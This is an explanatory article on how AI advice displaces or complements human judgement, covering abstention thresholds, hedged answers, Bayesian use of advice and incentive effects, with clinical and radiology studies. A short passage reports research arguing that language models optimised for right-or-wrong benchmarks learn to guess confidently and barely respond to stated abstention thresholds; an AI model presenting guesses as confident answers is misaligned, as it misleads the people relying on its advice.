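# When AI Advice Replaces Cautious Human Judgement: Substitution and Complementarity in AI-Assisted Decisions

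## What does it mean for AI advice to replace human judgement rather than add to it?

In an AI-assisted decision, an AI system gives advice and a person gives the final answer. For example, a clinician sees a patient with chest pain and shortness of breath. Working alone, she would have written down two possible diagnoses, pneumonia and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), and looked for a way to tell them apart. Instead, an AI tool reads the same notes and names pneumonia, and she writes that down. The advice may have improved her answer, replaced her own judgement, or done both.

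### The set-up and the three performances

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) describe the usual arrangement, in which the AI recommends and a human who remains accountable for the outcome decides. Their examples include systems that predict hospital readmission for doctors and systems that estimate for judges how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Much of the research assumes that the person then chooses between her own answer and the AI's. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) reserve the word "reliance" for this narrow case and contrast it with exchanges that can end in an answer neither side proposed at the start. Cautious people often produce such answers. For example, a clinician who has two illnesses in mind might add a third that the AI names and submit a list of all three.

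To find out what AI advice achieves, a researcher must compare how well the human alone, the AI alone, and the team (the human with AI advice) perform on the same cases. Augmentation means that the team does better than the human alone. Complementarity, which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) call synergy in *AutoAnalysis*, means that the team does better than either the human or the AI alone. Substitution concerns where the result came from. The AI's answer, information or way of deciding replaces the human's, so the human adds little to the result.

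People with AI advice can do better than people alone and still do worse than the AI alone. In figures that Bansal and colleagues collected from earlier work, online workers trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with AI advice, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. As augmentation, the advice was worth 23.5 percentage points, but an employer who let the AI sort the reviews by itself would have done 12.4 points better still. A worker who copied every AI answer without reading a single review would score 87.0%, an improvement of 35.9 points on the human alone, despite contributing nothing to the decisions.

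The real workers evidently did not behave like the copyist, or they would have matched the AI's score. They overruled the AI on some reviews and were wrong more often than right when they did. A team that scores below the AI has failed at complementarity, but its score alone cannot establish substitution, because ignoring good advice and following bad advice both lower the team's score. Telling these apart takes more than three averages, and researchers have built formal measures for this purpose.

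The same pattern appears in medicine. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, gave twenty clinicians 302 difficult published cases and asked for a differential diagnosis, the list of illnesses that could explain the patient's condition. The correct illness was among the first ten entries in 33.6% of the clinicians' unaided lists and in 59.1% of the lists from AMIE, a language model the researchers had optimised for diagnosis. Clinicians with AMIE's help reached 51.7%, which was lower than AMIE alone, even though they could add information from images and tables that AMIE never received.

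Many experiments cannot detect such a shortfall because they never measure the AI by itself. *AutoAnalysis*, a pooled analysis of experiments that AI agents keep up to date, covers 1,955 measured effects, of which only 171 come with a score for the AI alone. In those 171, the teams did worse, on average, than the better of their two members. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of research on chess, calls for all three baselines wherever the outcome permits them. Chess has tournaments for people, for engines and for people playing with engines, and the survey finds evidence of both substitution and complementarity in them. Some outcomes have no meaningful AI-alone score. When the aim is for a student to learn, for example, researchers can show only augmentation, meaning an improvement over the unaided student.

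### What advice can displace

When the clinician writes down pneumonia, the advice may have replaced her written answer, her way of deciding, or the effort and knowledge behind them. Her way of deciding is the policy by which she turns what she knows into an answer, such as listing every serious illness she cannot rule out. The effort and knowledge are her work reading the chart and what she remembers of similar patients. Her answer changed, and so did her way of deciding, since she named one illness where she would have hedged. It is unclear whether the advice also replaced her effort, because she may have gone back to the chart after seeing the advice and found a good reason to rule out the clot.

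AI advice can change a clinician's answer, the work behind it, or the habit of considering several illnesses without changing the others. A clinician who would have diagnosed pneumonia anyway may now do so without opening the chart, giving the same answer without the work. The answer can also change while the habit remains. In the study by McDuff and colleagues, 73 lists gained the correct illness only after the clinician had used AMIE, but clinicians still considered several illnesses, and the median list grew from six entries to eight. However, the researchers required at least three diagnoses per case, so the data could not show whether any clinician would otherwise have ended with only one.

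People can use less of what they know even when they keep working hard. The INSEAD working paper *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* describes an experiment in which radiologists assessed chest X-rays with varying access to AI predictions and to the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not see. When the radiologists could see the AI's prediction, they stayed active, but they engaged less with the history and their assessments stayed closer to the prediction. A measure of how hard they worked would have detected little of this change, because they were still working but paying less attention to the one thing they knew and the AI did not.

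### The kinds of cautious answer

Hedging is the way of deciding that matters most here. A cautious answer is any answer that avoids full commitment to one option, and ordinary conversation is full of them. Suppose someone asks when the last train leaves:

- "I don't know" is abstention, which some papers call judgement suspension.
- "Either 11.10 or 11.40" is a multi-option answer, one that names several possibilities, any of which may be true.
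- "Some time after eleven" is a less specific answer. It is likelier to be right than an exact time, and less useful.
- "There's about an even chance it's the 11.40" gives a middling probability.

An experiment can detect only the kinds of caution that its response format and scoring allow. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) asked people about small visual details in films and counted blank responses, random typing and professions of ignorance as abstention. A tentative "green?" counted as an answer, so a person who moved from "I don't know" to "green?" had stopped abstaining, though she was still hedging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) had doctors submit between one and three diagnoses after talking to a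 simulated patient. They could give several options but could not answer "I don't know". A fall in one kind of caution may therefore be a fall in caution generally, or a move to a kind that the researchers did not record.

### Where "crowding out" comes from

Several researchers describe these displacements as "crowding out", a term from economics that originally referred to government borrowing displacing private investment. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) explains how this happens in its analysis of a large 2025 tax and spending law. The government borrows savings that would otherwise have financed private projects. Interest rates rise, capital becomes more expensive for firms, and some investments become unprofitable. CBO estimates that a rise of one percentage point in the interest rate on ten-year government bonds reduces private investment by 4.6% a year, relative to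 a projection without the rise. Investment may therefore grow from one year to the next even while borrowing crowds out projects that firms would otherwise have started.

The phrase was later applied to motives instead of capital. Richard Titmuss, a British scholar of social policy, argued in *The Gift Relationship* (1970) that paying blood donors might reduce the supply of blood. Mellström and Johannesson tested this in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, a field experiment that randomly assigned 262 students in Gothenburg to separate rooms. In one room, students were invited to become donors without payment, and 43% agreed. In another, they were offered 50 kronor, about seven dollars, and 33% agreed, a difference that could be due to chance. Among women, the share fell from 52% to 30%, a statistically significant drop, while among men there was no clear effect. The experimenters had not planned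 to compare the sexes, so the result calls for some care. The wider evidence does not settle the matter in Titmuss's favour either. Niza, Tung and Marteau (2013) systematically reviewed the experiments in *Incentivizing Blood Donation*. According to *A fair exchange*, an article in favour of paying kidney donors, they found on limited evidence that incentives had no effect on the likelihood of giving blood.

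AI advice crowds out human judgement when it causes people to rely less on some strategy, make less effort or use less of their knowledge than they would have without it. This is a causal claim, and comparing decisions made with and without the advice can refute it. Agreement between person and AI is not enough to establish it. The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* reports that in 102,059 virtual primary care visits, clinicians chose the AI's top-ranked diagnosis 60.9% of the time after seeing the AI's output. Some would have chosen the same diagnosis anyway, but the figure doesn't show how many.

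Cusacovich and colleagues, one of whom is affiliated with the company that makes the tool they tested, ran the AI in the background even when doctors could not see it. This let them count how often doctors made the AI's mistake independently. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who never saw it still put the same wrong diagnosis first in 38.8% of cases, after statistical adjustment, compared with 55.8% for doctors who did see it. The 55.8% therefore overstates how often doctors copied the AI. The advice accounts for at most 17 percentage points of it, and the difference was not statistically significant in this study of 260 consultations.

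In the study by McDuff and colleagues, clinicians in a comparison group revised their lists with ordinary search tools and ended with a median of seven entries, up from six, so part of the growth with AMIE probably came from having a second look. The rest of the growth is the opposite of crowding out. Economists call it crowding in when public spending in a slack economy leads to more private investment.

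### Displacement is not yet harm

People usually do well to follow an adviser with a better record than their own. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge this, so they picked questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. That way, nobody could explain a drop in "I don't know" answers as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. Most advice is more accurate than the advice in their experiments. If the AI in the opening case is right about such patients far more often than the clinician is, then a careful person might also stop considering an embolism, though that depends on how harmful it would be to miss a clot.

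The INSEAD radiology experiment suggests one way to separate reasonable displacement from excessive displacement. It compared real radiologists with a model of an ideal radiologist who weighs each source of information by its precision. When the AI makes the evidence from the image more precise, the ideal radiologist rightly relies less on the patient's history. The real radiologists lost about 2.6 times as much of the history's value as the model prescribed. On that estimate, a little over a third of the displacement was reasonable and the rest was excessive, although this split depends on how accurate the model is.

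People can also hold on to their own judgement too firmly. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and gained nothing from them on average. The INSEAD experiment concerned something different, the value radiologists drew from the patient's history, so both results can be true despite the apparent tension. A radiologist could undervalue the AI's prediction and still let it distract her from the history.

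## When is it better to hedge, name several answers or decline to answer?

The clinician with two diagnoses in mind should sometimes write down both, depending on how likely she is to be right and how harmful a mistake would be compared with holding back. Decision theory combines these factors into a rule, which is simplest when she must either give one answer or decline to answer.

### The answering threshold

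Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 point and "I don't know" earns nothing. Someone who is right with probability p can expect p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1 points from answering, which is more than zero only if p is greater than one half. She should therefore answer only when she is more than 50% confident. The confidence she requires before committing to a single answer is her answering threshold.

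The more harm a wrong answer would do, the more confident someone should be before answering. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and declining scores zero. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score from answering is p - L(1 - p), which is positive when p is greater than L/(1 + L). A penalty of 3 points gives a threshold of 75%, and a penalty of 9 points gives 90%. With no penalty, even a wild guess is worth making. Two clinicians who are both 80% sure of pneumonia can therefore be right to act differently if a missed clot would be far more dangerous for one patient than for the other.

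In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive the penalty from the threshold. An examiner who wants answers only from people more than t confident should deduct t/(1 - t) points for each mistake. (Their text pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) Some large examinations deduct points for mistakes in this way, including India's engineering entrance examination and, formerly, the American SAT.

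The classic version of the rule comes from pattern recognition, in which a machine sorts inputs into classes. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best policy for a machine that may reject an input instead of classifying it. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer and c for a rejection. The machine should then reject an input whenever the probability of the most likely class is below 1 - c. No other policy makes fewer errors while rejecting the same share of inputs. If the penalty for a rejection is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the machine answers only when that probability is at least 80%. This is the same threshold as before in different units, since losing 4 points for an error and gaining 1 for a correct answer also gives 80%.

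The rule does not require exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a machine with a threshold of 80% does not need to distinguish a true probability of 88% from one of 96%, because it would give the same answer either way. A person doesn't need to put an exact number on her confidence either, but she does need to tell the cases above her threshold from those below it. If her sense of confidence is too unreliable for that, Chow's guarantee no longer holds.

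### How people decide what to withhold

Judging someone who may decline to answer takes two scores: coverage, the share of questions she answers, and selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are correct. She can nearly always raise her selective accuracy by answering only the questions she is surest of, but this lowers her coverage. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can abstain, describes a model as useless in practice if it almost always answers but is often wrong, or if it is very accurate but hardly ever answers.

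Psychologists studying memory had already found the same trade-off in people. *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) gives the example of a witness who names three of the five people present at an event. She has recalled only 60% of them, but everyone she named was there. If she adds a fourth name and that person wasn't there, her accuracy falls to 75%.

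In their account, a person who is asked a question first retrieves the best answer she can find. She then judges how likely it is to be correct, which they call monitoring. She gives the answer only if her confidence reaches an answering threshold, which they call control. People set this threshold according to what they stand to gain from a right answer and lose from a wrong one.

To test this, Koriat and Goldsmith gave 71 students in Haifa sixty general-knowledge questions twice. Half the students had to produce the answers from memory, and half chose from five options. The first time, the students had to answer every question and say how confident they were in each answer. The second time, they could skip questions. Some earned one shekel for each correct answer and lost one for each mistake, while others earned one for each correct answer and lost ten for each mistake. The results for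 those who answered from memory were as follows.

| Condition | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Correct answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer everything | 100% | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| May skip; a mistake costs 1 | 50% | 76.4% | 38.0% |
| May skip; a mistake costs 10 | 43% | 88.1% | 38.5% |

The extra caution in the bottom row reduced the number of correct answers, but the last column doesn't show this because the students who faced the heavy penalty happened to know more from the start. After adjusting for this, and including the students who chose from options, Koriat and Goldsmith found that students got 44.6% of all questions right under the light penalty and 39.1% under the heavy one.

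The students chose whether to answer or skip a question largely by how confident they were, and a single confidence threshold for each student reproduced 92% of these decisions. The average threshold was 0.61 under the light penalty and 0.84 under the heavy one, compared with ideal values of 0.50 and 0.91. It was therefore higher under the heavy penalty, as it should be, but the difference was smaller than ideal. These estimates are upper limits, so the students' true thresholds may be lower. Students under the light penalty may therefore have been closer to the ideal than they appear. Those under the heavy penalty were too willing to answer, since even the upper limit is below the ideal on average.

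Declining to answer helps only to the extent that people can tell which of their answers are right. In a second experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith mixed ordinary questions with deceptive ones, to which many people confidently give the same wrong answer, such as Sydney for the capital of Australia. Being free to skip questions raised accuracy from 27.9% to 75.0% on the ordinary questions, but only from 11.8% to 21.0% on the deceptive ones. Since a wrong answer lost as much as a correct one earned, the students would have done better to skip all the deceptive questions. They required nearly the same level of confidence before answering either kind of question, but on the deceptive ones their confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right.

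The deceptive questions were also harder, which might have explained the difference. Koriat and Goldsmith therefore put together a set of non-deceptive questions on which students did just as badly when forced to answer, getting 11.2% right. When students could skip questions in that set, 63.0% of the answers they gave were correct. People who know very little can still answer accurately if they can tell which of their answers are right and skip the other questions.

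*No Special K!* (2007) describes two experiments with SAT questions and argues that signal detection theory, a general theory of how people separate signal from noise, is a viable alternative to this account. The dispute is largely about how to measure a person's ability to tell her right answers from her wrong ones. Both accounts include a threshold that people can raise or lower.

People also control how specific their answers are. This extends the theory, and Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) call it control over "grain size". Someone might only be guessing that the last train leaves at 11.40 but be almost certain that it leaves between 11.30 and midnight, so she must again decide how much confidence to require. If she gives the range, she still passes on some of what she knows, unlike someone who skips the question.

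### Naming more than one answer

Multi-option answers work in a similar way. In a constructed example, someone has to identify which of three options is true, and gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. She may name as many options as she likes. She scores 1 point for naming only the true option, half a point for naming two options that include it, and nothing for naming all three. If she leaves out the true option, she loses 1 point.

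| Answer | Chance that it includes the truth | Score if it does | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The likeliest option | 45% | 1 | -0.10 |
| The two likeliest options | 80% | 0.5 | +0.20 |
| All three options | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Her best answer is the pair. A correct pair earns half as much as a correct single answer, but the pair is wrong only 20% of the time, compared with 55% for the single answer. Naming all three is never wrong but earns nothing, so here it is equivalent to saying "I don't know".

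Under this scoring, naming two answers beats naming one whenever the second is more than a third as likely as the first. It beats naming all three whenever the two together are more than two-thirds likely. If the probabilities had been 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, she should have named only the first. With the original probabilities but a different penalty for a miss, naming one answer would be best if the penalty were below about 0.14 points, and naming all three would be best if it were above 2.

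Now suppose an AI offers a single answer and is right in half of such cases. If she adopts its answer every time, her single-answer accuracy rises from 45% to 50%, but her average score falls from +0.20 to 0. The AI would have to be right 60% of the time to match the average score of her pair. If its accuracy is between 45% and 60%, copying it is better than giving her own best guess but worse than naming her pair. She might do better than both the AI's answer and her original pair by using the advice to revise her three probabilities without copying it.

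An experimenter who asked everyone for exactly one answer would miss this loss. The pair would never appear in the data, and the results would show that AI advice had improved accuracy by 5 percentage points. Forced-choice scoring hides the value of caution because it removes cautious answers or counts them as failures. Koriat and Goldsmith's data from real students show the same problem. Students who could skip questions under the light penalty got 38 out of every 100 right, compared with 47 for students forced to answer. But they also made only about 12 mistakes, compared with 53. If each correct answer gains a point and each mistake loses one, they score about +26 instead of -7.

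The measure can also mislead in the other direction. An experimenter who recorded only whether the list contained the truth would give top marks to anyone who named all three options. Anyone judging a cautious answer has to decide in advance how much to reward precision and how much to penalize a miss, and people who use the answer differently will reasonably choose different weights.

AI developers face this problem with their own systems. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give partial credit. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, a model can never improve its score by abstaining, however unsure it is. They argue that optimising models for such tests encourages confident guessing, and they repeat the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes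 hallucinations* (2026). If they are right, the person in the example may be getting advice from a model whose training favoured a single answer in the same cases where she would have given two.

Stating the penalty in the instructions does not reliably fix this. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of small open models, telling each to abstain below a given confidence. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. The models responded to the wording but hardly to the stakes, whereas Koriat and Goldsmith's students became stricter about answering when the penalty for mistakes rose. Larger models do somewhat better. Moon reports that four frontier models in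 Kalai and colleagues' work abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored lower than if they had never answered.

### When hedging is poor judgement

Still, caution is not good in itself. A person whose threshold should be 50% but who answers only above 90% withholds many answers worth giving. With equal stakes, she gives up an average of 0.6 points on each question she declines at 80% confidence.

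Some hedges also fail because nobody can act on them. "Some time after eleven" is a true answer about the last train, but it doesn't help a traveller decide when to leave for the station. A list of ten possible illnesses will often include the right one, but it doesn't help a doctor decide which test to order first. The pair in the constructed example was worth half a point only on the assumption that someone could use it. A pair such as "left or right" is worth no more than "I don't know" to a surgeon who must choose which knee to operate on.

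A doctor who ignores the downsides of referral will refer too many patients. The basic rule scores "I don't know" at zero, but referring a patient to a specialist takes up the specialist's time and makes the patient wait. Suppose a correct diagnosis earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and a referral loses 1. The doctor should then make the diagnosis herself whenever she is more than 50% confident. If she scores the referral at zero instead, she will wait until she is 75% confident and refer many patients she should have diagnosed herself. A referral can also be worth more than zero. If the specialist is reliable enough that a referral is worth 0.6 points, even after the delay, the doctor should refer unless she is at least 90% confident.

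In defensive practice, the doctor may judge the probabilities well but weigh the wrong consequences. A missed diagnosis might bring her a lawsuit, while an unnecessary scan does her no harm. If she privately counts a mistake as a loss of 19 points and a referral as no loss, her threshold becomes 95%. For every patient between 50% and 95%, the referral protects her at the expense of the patient or the health service. Her caution looks the same on the chart as justified caution. A fall in hedging after AI advice could therefore be an improvement, if most of the hedges that disappeared were defensive.

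### Hedging and delegation as strategies

Hedging is one of several ways in which people cope with decisions they find hard. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998), in *Second-Order Decisions*, describe eight strategies that people and institutions use to avoid a difficult choice or make it easier:

- **Rules** settle the matter in advance, such as never borrowing money.
- **Presumptions** settle it unless special circumstances arise.
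- **Standards**, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", guide the choice but leave some judgement for later.
- **Routines** are deliberate habits, such as always taking the same road to work.
- **Small steps** are limited, reversible decisions that leave the larger question open.
- **Picking** means choosing without a reason, for example by tossing a coin.
- **Delegation** hands the decision to someone else.
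- **Heuristics** are mental shortcuts, such as voting by party.

Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit think a sensible person tries to keep down the combined total of the burden of making a decision and the harm from getting it wrong. The burden includes time and money, but also anxiety, expected regret and the weight of feeling responsible. This helps explain defensive hedging, because people sometimes want to avoid a decision even when they would get it right. They mention the political philosopher Jean Bodin, who defended independent courts partly because they let a king blame the judges for a necessary but unpopular ruling.

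Hedging, which their list does not name, overlaps with two of its strategies, small steps and delegation. A clinician who writes down two diagnoses and orders a test to separate them is taking a small step, while one who says "I don't know" and calls a specialist is delegating. Small steps keep the burden of deciding fairly low throughout, whereas delegation spares the person who delegates but may leave a lot of work to whoever takes over.

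People can also delegate to an AI adviser. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, classify acting on an AI's recommendation as delegation in this sense. Delegation can range from asking for an opinion to giving up all control, and a person who always writes down what the AI says has in effect given up control.

An AI also makes delegation much easier, since a language model answers in seconds while a specialist has to find an hour for the patient. A clinician who hedged mainly to avoid the effort of working out the answer has less reason to hedge once she has this help. A clinician who hedged because the chart fits two illnesses equally well still has reason to hedge, unless the AI can distinguish them better than she can. Both clinicians may be equally tempted to accept a single answer on the screen, but only the first should accept it quickly.

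Delegation can also narrow the question. Benk and Sokol imagine a hiker at a fork in the path, in thick fog, with a storm on the way. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and is injured. Before consulting the tool, she could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked someone with more experience. The tool's advice did not address whether she should take either path yet.

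## When is it right to drop a cautious answer after AI advice?

A clinician who is hedging between pneumonia and a blood clot should treat the AI's answer as evidence, much as she would a test result. If it raises her confidence in one illness above her threshold for answering, she should name that illness alone. Otherwise she should keep the hedge, even if the AI is usually right.

### Advice as evidence

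Suppose the clinician must be 80% confident before she commits, and she thinks pneumonia is 60% likely and a clot 40% likely. Her odds are 1.5 to 1 in favour of pneumonia, and she needs 4 to 1. The AI then names pneumonia. She knows from experience that it does so for 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those with a clot, so this advice is four times as likely if the patient has pneumonia. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, she should multiply her odds by four. They rise to 6 to 1, a probability of 86%, so she should commit.

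Multiplying her odds by four is correct only if the AI's evidence is independent of hers. But the AI read the same notes, and it may have relied on the same fever that made her suspect pneumonia. Suppose she had already used half of the AI's evidence. A factor of 4 is equivalent to two equal pieces of evidence that each double the odds. She has already counted one of them, so the advice should only double her odds, to 3 to 1, or 75%, and she should keep the hedge.

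| The AI's advice | Odds of pneumonia | Probability of pneumonia | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | Hedge |
| Pneumonia, from independent evidence | 6 to 1 | 86% | Commit |
| Pneumonia, from evidence she has half used already | 3 to 1 | 75% | Hedge |
| Clot, from independent evidence | 0.375 to 1 | 27% | Hedge |

With an 80% threshold, a wrong answer loses 4 points for every point that a right answer earns. A clinician who overlooks the overlap believes she is 86% likely to be right, so she expects to gain about 0.29 points by committing to an answer. Her true probability of being right is 75%, so she loses 0.25 points on average.

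The same reasoning applies to answers that name several possibilities. In the earlier example with three options, a person who named the two most likely averaged 0.20 points, and copying an AI that was right half the time reduced her average to zero. Suppose she instead uses the AI's answer as evidence, the AI's evidence is independent of hers, and its errors are split equally between the two wrong options. The odds of the option the AI names then double against each of the others. Whichever option that is, her best answer is still to name two options, though sometimes a different two, and her average score rises to about 0.22.

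Real users rarely know how often an AI is right on the kind of question they are asking. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) point out in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* that without this knowledge there is no single correct way to update, because the right update depends on what the person assumes about the AI. This makes it harder to call someone irrational for dropping a cautious answer. In the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, accepting the AI's answers was nearly always a mistake in hindsight. But a participant who had found such tools right four times out of five, and who saw no reason for film details to be different, could have reasoned correctly and still accepted the AI's answer.

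To study how people update, Kovach and colleagues showed 377 US residents 160 photographs of faces each and asked how likely it was that the person was over 21. An AI then gave its advice, either "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and the participants estimated again. Their estimates moved towards the advice by an average of 7 percentage points. The estimates moved most when participants had been nearly certain and the AI contradicted them, and less when they had been unsure. Bayes' rule implies roughly the opposite. For example, advice that multiplies the odds by four should move a 50% belief to 80%, but a 2% belief only to about 8%.

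On average, participants who already thought a face was more than 62% likely to be over 21 did not change their estimate when the AI agreed with them, although fewer than half of the participants showed such a cut-off individually. The overall pattern was the same whether or not participants were told how accurate the AI was. If the advice added any information to their own impression, agreement should have made them more confident. Some people may therefore keep a cautious answer for too long after hearing good advice.

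### What the AI adds to what a person already knows

The AI was equally accurate in both cases, but whether the clinician should commit depended on how much its evidence overlapped with hers. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, build a general theory around this point. They define the value of information as the largest reduction in average loss that someone could achieve by using it. An adviser's usefulness depends on its marginal value, which is the value of the human's and the AI's information together minus the value of the human's alone.

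An AI can add much more value to a human's judgement than it has on its own. In one example, a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises a patient's chance of having the disease to only 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If treatment requires 80% confidence, neither flag has any value alone because it can't change what the doctor does, but together they can justify treatment. Economists call such pieces of information complements.

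Two pieces of information can also be substitutes, meaning that each is worth less to someone who already has the other. An AI that reads the same X-ray as an expert radiologist may be very useful to a novice but add almost nothing for the expert. "Substitute" here describes the information, not the person's behaviour, but the two are connected because a person has less to contribute, and loses less by copying the AI, when its information is a close substitute for their own.

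The same two pieces of information can be complements in one decision and substitutes in another. If the treatment for the rare disease were so harmless that a 1% chance justified it, one flag would be enough, and the second would add little. *When are signals complements or substitutes?* (Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer, 2013) uses a stricter definition, which counts signals as complements only if each makes the other more valuable in every possible decision. By that standard, the two flags are neither complements nor substitutes. So nobody can judge how much an AI adds to a doctor's knowledge without specifying the decision and its threshold.

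People also have to use the information well. Amin and colleagues show that, for squared error and some related measures of loss, the improvement from AI advice equals its marginal value minus a penalty for misusing it, so advice makes a person worse off when the penalty exceeds the marginal value. They focus on one kind of misuse, correlation neglect, in which a person treats the AI's evidence as independent of her own when it isn't. The clinician who moved to 86% when she should have moved to 75% made this mistake.

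In their main model, a person estimates an unknown quantity. She and the AI each average a set of noisy clues from a common pool, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that she already has. The table below applies the model's formulas to a person whose own clues tell her as much as her background knowledge does. The AI's strength is the precision of its evidence relative to hers, so an AI of strength 1 has evidence as precise as hers.

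| Overlap | Human alone is best | Team is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | AI strength below 1.55 | AI strength above 1.55 |
| 67% | AI strength below 0.68 | AI strength from 0.68 to 1.10 | AI strength above 1.10 |
| 85% | AI strength below 1 | Never | AI strength above 1 |

Amin and colleagues call these three regimes impairment, complementarity and automation. When the AI's information overlaps little with the person's, even a weak AI helps, because most of what it offers is new. With more overlap, a weak AI does harm, because the person counts the shared clues twice and gains few new ones. Once the overlap is very high, the team is never the best choice. A strong enough AI does best alone at every level of overlap, but only because the person keeps counting shared clues twice. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the AI alone,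 so teaching people to allow for overlap would widen the range in which teams are worthwhile.

Amin and colleagues argue that a better AI may overlap with what people know about as much as a weaker one does, because an AI that gathers more clues from the same pool picks up familiar and unfamiliar ones in about the same proportions. New kinds of data would change the overlap, for instance if a diagnostic AI that had only read notes gained access to a heart monitor. The argument assumes that the AI draws its clues at random from whatever it can access. Developers could reduce the overlap by deliberately training an AI on what experts tend to miss, which the researchers recommend.

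In the impairment regime, the person's estimates suffer a fairly small loss of accuracy. In the setting of the table, a 67% overlap raises her average squared error by at most about 2%, and even complete overlap raises it by at most 12.5%. Her confidence is distorted much more. If the overlap is 67% and the AI's evidence is half as strong as hers, she will believe that her average squared error has fallen by 20%, when it has actually risen by about 1%. The person in this model always gives an estimate, so the small loss of accuracy is the only harm she suffers. Someone who must decide whether to hedge would compare her inflated confidence with her threshold and commit too often.

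There is some evidence that experts neglect correlation in practice. Kovach and colleagues report that, in the radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the model that best fitted radiologists' beliefs assumed that they ignored the dependence between the AI's prediction and their own reading. The radiologists also gave the AI too little weight, and these errors work in opposite directions. In the opening example, a clinician who ignored the overlap but also gave the advice half weight would double her odds and reach the correct 75% by accident. Correcting only one of the errors could make her decisions worse.

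### When a more accurate AI leads to fewer correct decisions

Even someone who weighs the evidence perfectly may follow the AI too much if she has personal reasons to agree with it. *Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, working paper 2024, published in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2025) analyses a person whose rewards depend on whether the AI was right as well as whether she was. She may get extra credit for being right when the AI is wrong, or extra blame for being wrong when the AI is right. The paper shows that, under such rewards, a slightly more accurate AI can lead to fewer correct decisions.

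In one of the paper's numerical cases, a person must say which of two states is true. One state holds 60% of the time. Her reading is right 80% of the time, and the AI's reading is independent of hers. One set of rewards that fits this case gives her 1 point for a correct decision, takes away 1 point if she and the AI are both wrong, and takes away 3 if only she is wrong.

If the AI is right less than 75% of the time, she does best to use both readings and name the rarer state only when both point to it. With an AI just below 75%, this makes her right 81% of the time, better than either could do alone. Once the AI's accuracy passes 75%, she does best for herself by copying it every time. Her accuracy then drops to 75%, lower than the 80% she would reach with no AI.

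The switch happens because of cases where the AI names the rarer state and she sees signs of the common one. When the AI is right 75% of the time, the common state is still twice as likely to be true in these cases. If she overrules the AI, she has a two-thirds chance of gaining 1 point and a one-third chance of losing 3, an average loss of a third of a point. If she follows it, she has a two-thirds chance of being wrong along with the AI and losing 1 point, and a one-third chance of gaining 1, which gives the same average loss. Once the AI is even slightly more accurate, following it loses less on average, although her own answer is still much more likely to be right.

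The drop in accuracy depends entirely on the extra penalty for being wrong alone. If being wrong alone were penalised no more than being wrong along with the AI, she would keep using both readings until the AI's accuracy reached 86%, and switching at that point would not reduce her accuracy. Lagziel and Tsodikovich therefore suggest adjusting liability and rewards so that people care only about making the correct decision. The opposite problem arises when being right alone earns a large enough bonus. A person whose own skill improves slightly may then start ignoring a useful AI, and her accuracy can fall by the same amount, from 81% to 75%.

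These results describe a hypothetical person. An organisation would probably see a more gradual change, because its employees would differ in skill and fear of blame and so would switch at different points. The model also leaves out hedging. In the disputed cases, both available answers lose a third of a point on average, so she would do better to say "I don't know" if that scored zero. She copies the AI partly because she can't give a cautious answer.

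### Other reasons for giving up a hedge

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, study a similar penalty, but in their model the recommendation directly changes a person's threshold for acting. They describe a judge who must release or jail a defendant. Suppose that jailing a harmless person and releasing someone who reoffends are equally bad. The judge should then release anyone whose risk of reoffending is 50% or less. But if an algorithm recommends jail, the judge may fear trouble for a mistaken release. If that fear makes the mistake feel three times as bad, the judge will release only defendants whose risk is 25% or less.

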